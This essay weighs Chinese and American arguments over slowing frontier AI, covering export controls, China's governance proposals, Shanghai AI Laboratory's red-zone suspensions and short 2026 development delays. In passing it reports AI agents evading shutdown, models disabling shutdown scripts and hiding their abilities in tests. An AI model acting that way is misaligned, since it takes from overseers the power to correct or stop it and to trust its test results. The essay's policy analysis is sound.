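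The main weakness of this argument is that it does not separate economic harm from the harm an uncontrolled AI could cause. Losing access to chips would hurt China's economy, but it might also delay a Chinese laboratory from training a model it could not control. Anthropic also gives a political reason for the controls, arguing that democracies must lead in AI and should not help the Chinese Communist Party catch up, because whoever leads can shape the rules.

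The Global Times commentary replies that splitting the world's AI industry would make loss of control more likely. It offers no evidence, but the claim is plausible. A Chinese company that found its agents evading shutdown would have less reason to warn American companies if it expected Washington to use the admission to justify new sanctions. Controls may therefore slow a dangerous project but also make it harder for outsiders to learn about it. Which effect matters more depends on how much the controls slow China, and several Chinese models released in 2026 came close to the frontier despite them.

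### The argument from poorer countries' right to develop

Chinese diplomats usually argue more broadly that AI could help poor countries grow, and that those countries have as much right to it as rich ones. They say it would be unfair for the countries that already have the best models to set limits that stop others from benefiting. At the World AI Conference in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang said AI should be an international public good, and the science minister, Yin Hejun, named technological monopolies and the divide between countries as major problems.

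This is a strong argument against hoarding the technology, but a much weaker one against slowing the development of more advanced models. A rural clinic that needs to translate medical advice can use an existing open model and does not need a new one that is better at hacking. Poor countries may also be the least able to repair their networks after a large cyberattack or contain an epidemic, so they have a lot to lose from a reckless AI race.

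A defender of the Chinese position could reply that today's frontier model is the basis for the cheap model of two years from now. Delaying the frontier model by a year might also delay the cheap one by a year, leaving some people without better medicine or teaching in the meantime. This is a real drawback, and Amodei, who expects AI to cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, should take it seriously. Poor countries could reasonably demand a say in any limit and a share of the benefits. But China's leading developers are not in the position of a rural clinic, and poor countries' right to develop does not by itself give those developers a reason to go faster.

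### The argument that safety comes through development

The fourth argument is that people learn to make AI safe by building it. Researchers cannot study dangerous behaviour in models too weak to show it, and defenders need capable models to find flaws before attackers do. Economic growth also pays for research. On this view, a country that stopped developing AI would know less about its dangers and have fewer defences. Eric Xu of Huawei reasoned this way when he suggested that Chinese developers might need to speed up to feel the risks their American competitors describe.

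Amodei partly agrees. He thinks the pause that some scientists proposed in 2023 "made little sense" because the models of the time were too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks in any significant way. Trying to align them, he writes, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But he considers current models an almost endless source of insight into what can go wrong.

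The main question is therefore whether researchers still need stronger models to learn more. Amodei has the stronger argument here. TC260 already describes models that disable shutdown scripts and hide their abilities in tests, and nobody has a reliable remedy for either, so researchers have plenty to work on. The need for better defences is a good reason to develop some abilities quickly, such as repairing software, but not to develop every ability as fast as possible.

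Zheng Nanning, a computer scientist who had briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, gave one of the clearest Chinese warnings about speed. In Shanghai that July, he said that once AI directs its own training, it could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". According to Concordia AI, he also thought hasty deployment might give a company or country a temporary advantage but would probably make AI harder to explain and oversee.

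### The Global AI Governance Action Plan and the World AI Cooperation Organization

China has put these ideas into two international proposals, announced at the July 2025 conference. The Global AI Governance Action Plan contains 13 proposals on innovation, infrastructure, sustainability and safety. It calls for risk assessments, emergency responses, more safety research and a global system for sharing information about threats. It also proposes safety guidelines for open-source communities and shared platforms for safety tests, with countries recognising each other's results. None of the safety measures that Concordia AI lists would pause development or limit capability, so countries could adopt them all while continuing development at full speed.

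The plan was published in the conference's name, not the central government's, and did not specify which body would carry it out. The clearest progress on its proposals has been at the United Nations. The plan supported the early launch of a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI. The General Assembly created both in August 2025, and the dialogue met in Geneva in July 2026. China can take only limited credit, because UN members had already promised both in 2024. Zhou Bowen was still calling for mutual recognition in March 2026.

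The World AI Cooperation Organization is supposed to be a permanent institution. When Li Qiang proposed it, officials gave it a provisional headquarters in Shanghai and three goals, two of them about development: deeper cooperation on innovation, a narrower gap between rich and poor countries, and coordinated governance. Ma Zhaoxu, a vice minister of foreign affairs, invited other countries to help design it, but there was no timetable. Xi promoted the idea again at the Asia-Pacific summit that autumn, where discussions of AI focused more on development than on safety, according to AI Safety in China.

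As announced, neither proposal gave anyone the power to hold back a model, and by late 2026 neither is known to have done so. That September, China and the United States agreed directly with each other on a channel for AI incidents. The organisation could still help with restraint, because poorer countries would be more likely to accept limits from a body they had helped to design than from a group of American companies. But its founders would first have to make setting limits part of its purpose.

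### Chinese support for conditional limits

Some Chinese experts favour halting AI work under certain conditions. The scientists who signed the 2024 Venice statement, including several from China, would let governments require independent experts to approve further training of a highly capable model. Zhou Hui's "safety valve" would let China's cabinet suspend particular technologies, and the World Internet Conference's expert committee has proposed international procedures for suspending risky experiments.

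All of these limits depend on evidence of danger, whereas Ma and the Global Times attack a general slowdown whose terms Americans would set. An expert can consistently support the limits and oppose the slowdown. Xiao Qian, who attributed Amodei's essay to commercial interests, had argued in May that the idea of an "AI race" was deeply problematic, according to Concordia AI. Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called in January for the two governments to resume official talks on AI. Concordia AI cautions that such views are not official policy, although they help shape the debate in China.

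The official position is also closer to Amodei's on the dangers than the exchange of insults suggests. In the same week as the dispute, TC260 issued the third version of its framework, with warnings about agents and self-improving AI. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher quoted by The News International, sees "more common ground than people might assume". Amodei and TC260 agree mostly on what could go wrong. Amodei concludes that companies should slow down, while TC260 asks for vigilance, monitoring and emergency plans.

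### Is "suspend" compatible with the official position?

Under Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework, a developer should suspend development, deployment or both when a model reaches the red zone. Such a suspension differs from the slowdowns the government rejects because it affects one model, lasts only until the developer has reduced the risk and requires no concession to a foreign rival. It resembles the official "bottom line", under which innovation comes first until a risk becomes unacceptable. Officials also appear comfortable with the laboratory's ideas. At the 2025 conference, Huo Fupeng, who directs a centre under the National Development and Reform Commission, praised the AI-45° Law as a leading example of Chinese thinking on frontier safety.

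The conflict would appear if several models reached the red zone at once. Suppose the best models of three Chinese developers could all guide a novice through making a pathogen, and their American rivals had similar models and kept developing them. Under the framework, all three Chinese developers should suspend work, which would amount to a national slowdown while America pulled ahead. The government would then have to either order the developers to continue, which it could do because the framework is voluntary, or insist on the laboratory's red line and accept falling behind, despite its objection to doing so.

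The two positions are therefore compatible in principle, as long as red-zone models are rare. If they were common, nobody knows which position would prevail. The government's draft export controls show that it is willing to restrict its companies' models for the sake of *anquan*, but keeping a model inside China is much easier to reconcile with national competition than not building it.

### The Western retreat from pausing alone

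Western developers face the same choice and have mostly made the same decision. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its general commitment to pause, arguing that careless competitors would carry on. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a commentary on Amodei's essay, Downes (2026) relays Anthropic's view that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation Anthropic wants. The Chinese critics make nearly the same argument about countries rather than companies.

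Amodei went further in a second essay on 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calling a pause in AI "both infeasible and undesirable" (Amodei, 2026). His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that he believes people can build it safely. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Amodei does say Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible.

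Yet Anthropic also announced some restraint of its own. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one, and it delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, according to the newsletter writer Michael Parekh. All known delays by developers in 2026 are fairly short.

| Developer | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Training to prepare models for release | About two weeks |
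| Z.AI, August | The weights of GLM-5.3 | Two weeks |
| Anthropic, from November | Use of a new model to improve its successor | 14 days |
| Anthropic, from November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks |

OpenAI also put its largest training run on hold. These delays, one of them by a Chinese company, disprove Ma's prediction that no company will slow down. They are still much smaller than Amodei thinks necessary. He wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model works on its successor, at least four times as long as Anthropic's own wait. Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares rose by about 8 per cent in early trading on the day of the announcement, so investors evidently did not see the restraint as a serious sacrifice.

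Chinese developers have had fewer commitments to weaken or drop because most never promised to pause. The exceptions are the few that signed the Seoul commitments, including Z.AI and MiniMax. By signing, Z.AI promised to hold back a model that is too risky. Its two-week delay was consistent with that promise, but the company has not published the thresholds that would show when it should delay longer.

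American politicians cite China as the reason not to slow down, and Chinese commentators cite America's lead as the reason China shouldn't. Better verification could end this stalemate if both countries were willing to slow down together, but it would not be enough if either mainly wants to be ahead. Each has a reason to suspect this of the other, since Amodei wants to widen the American lead and China will discuss a slowdown only on its own terms.
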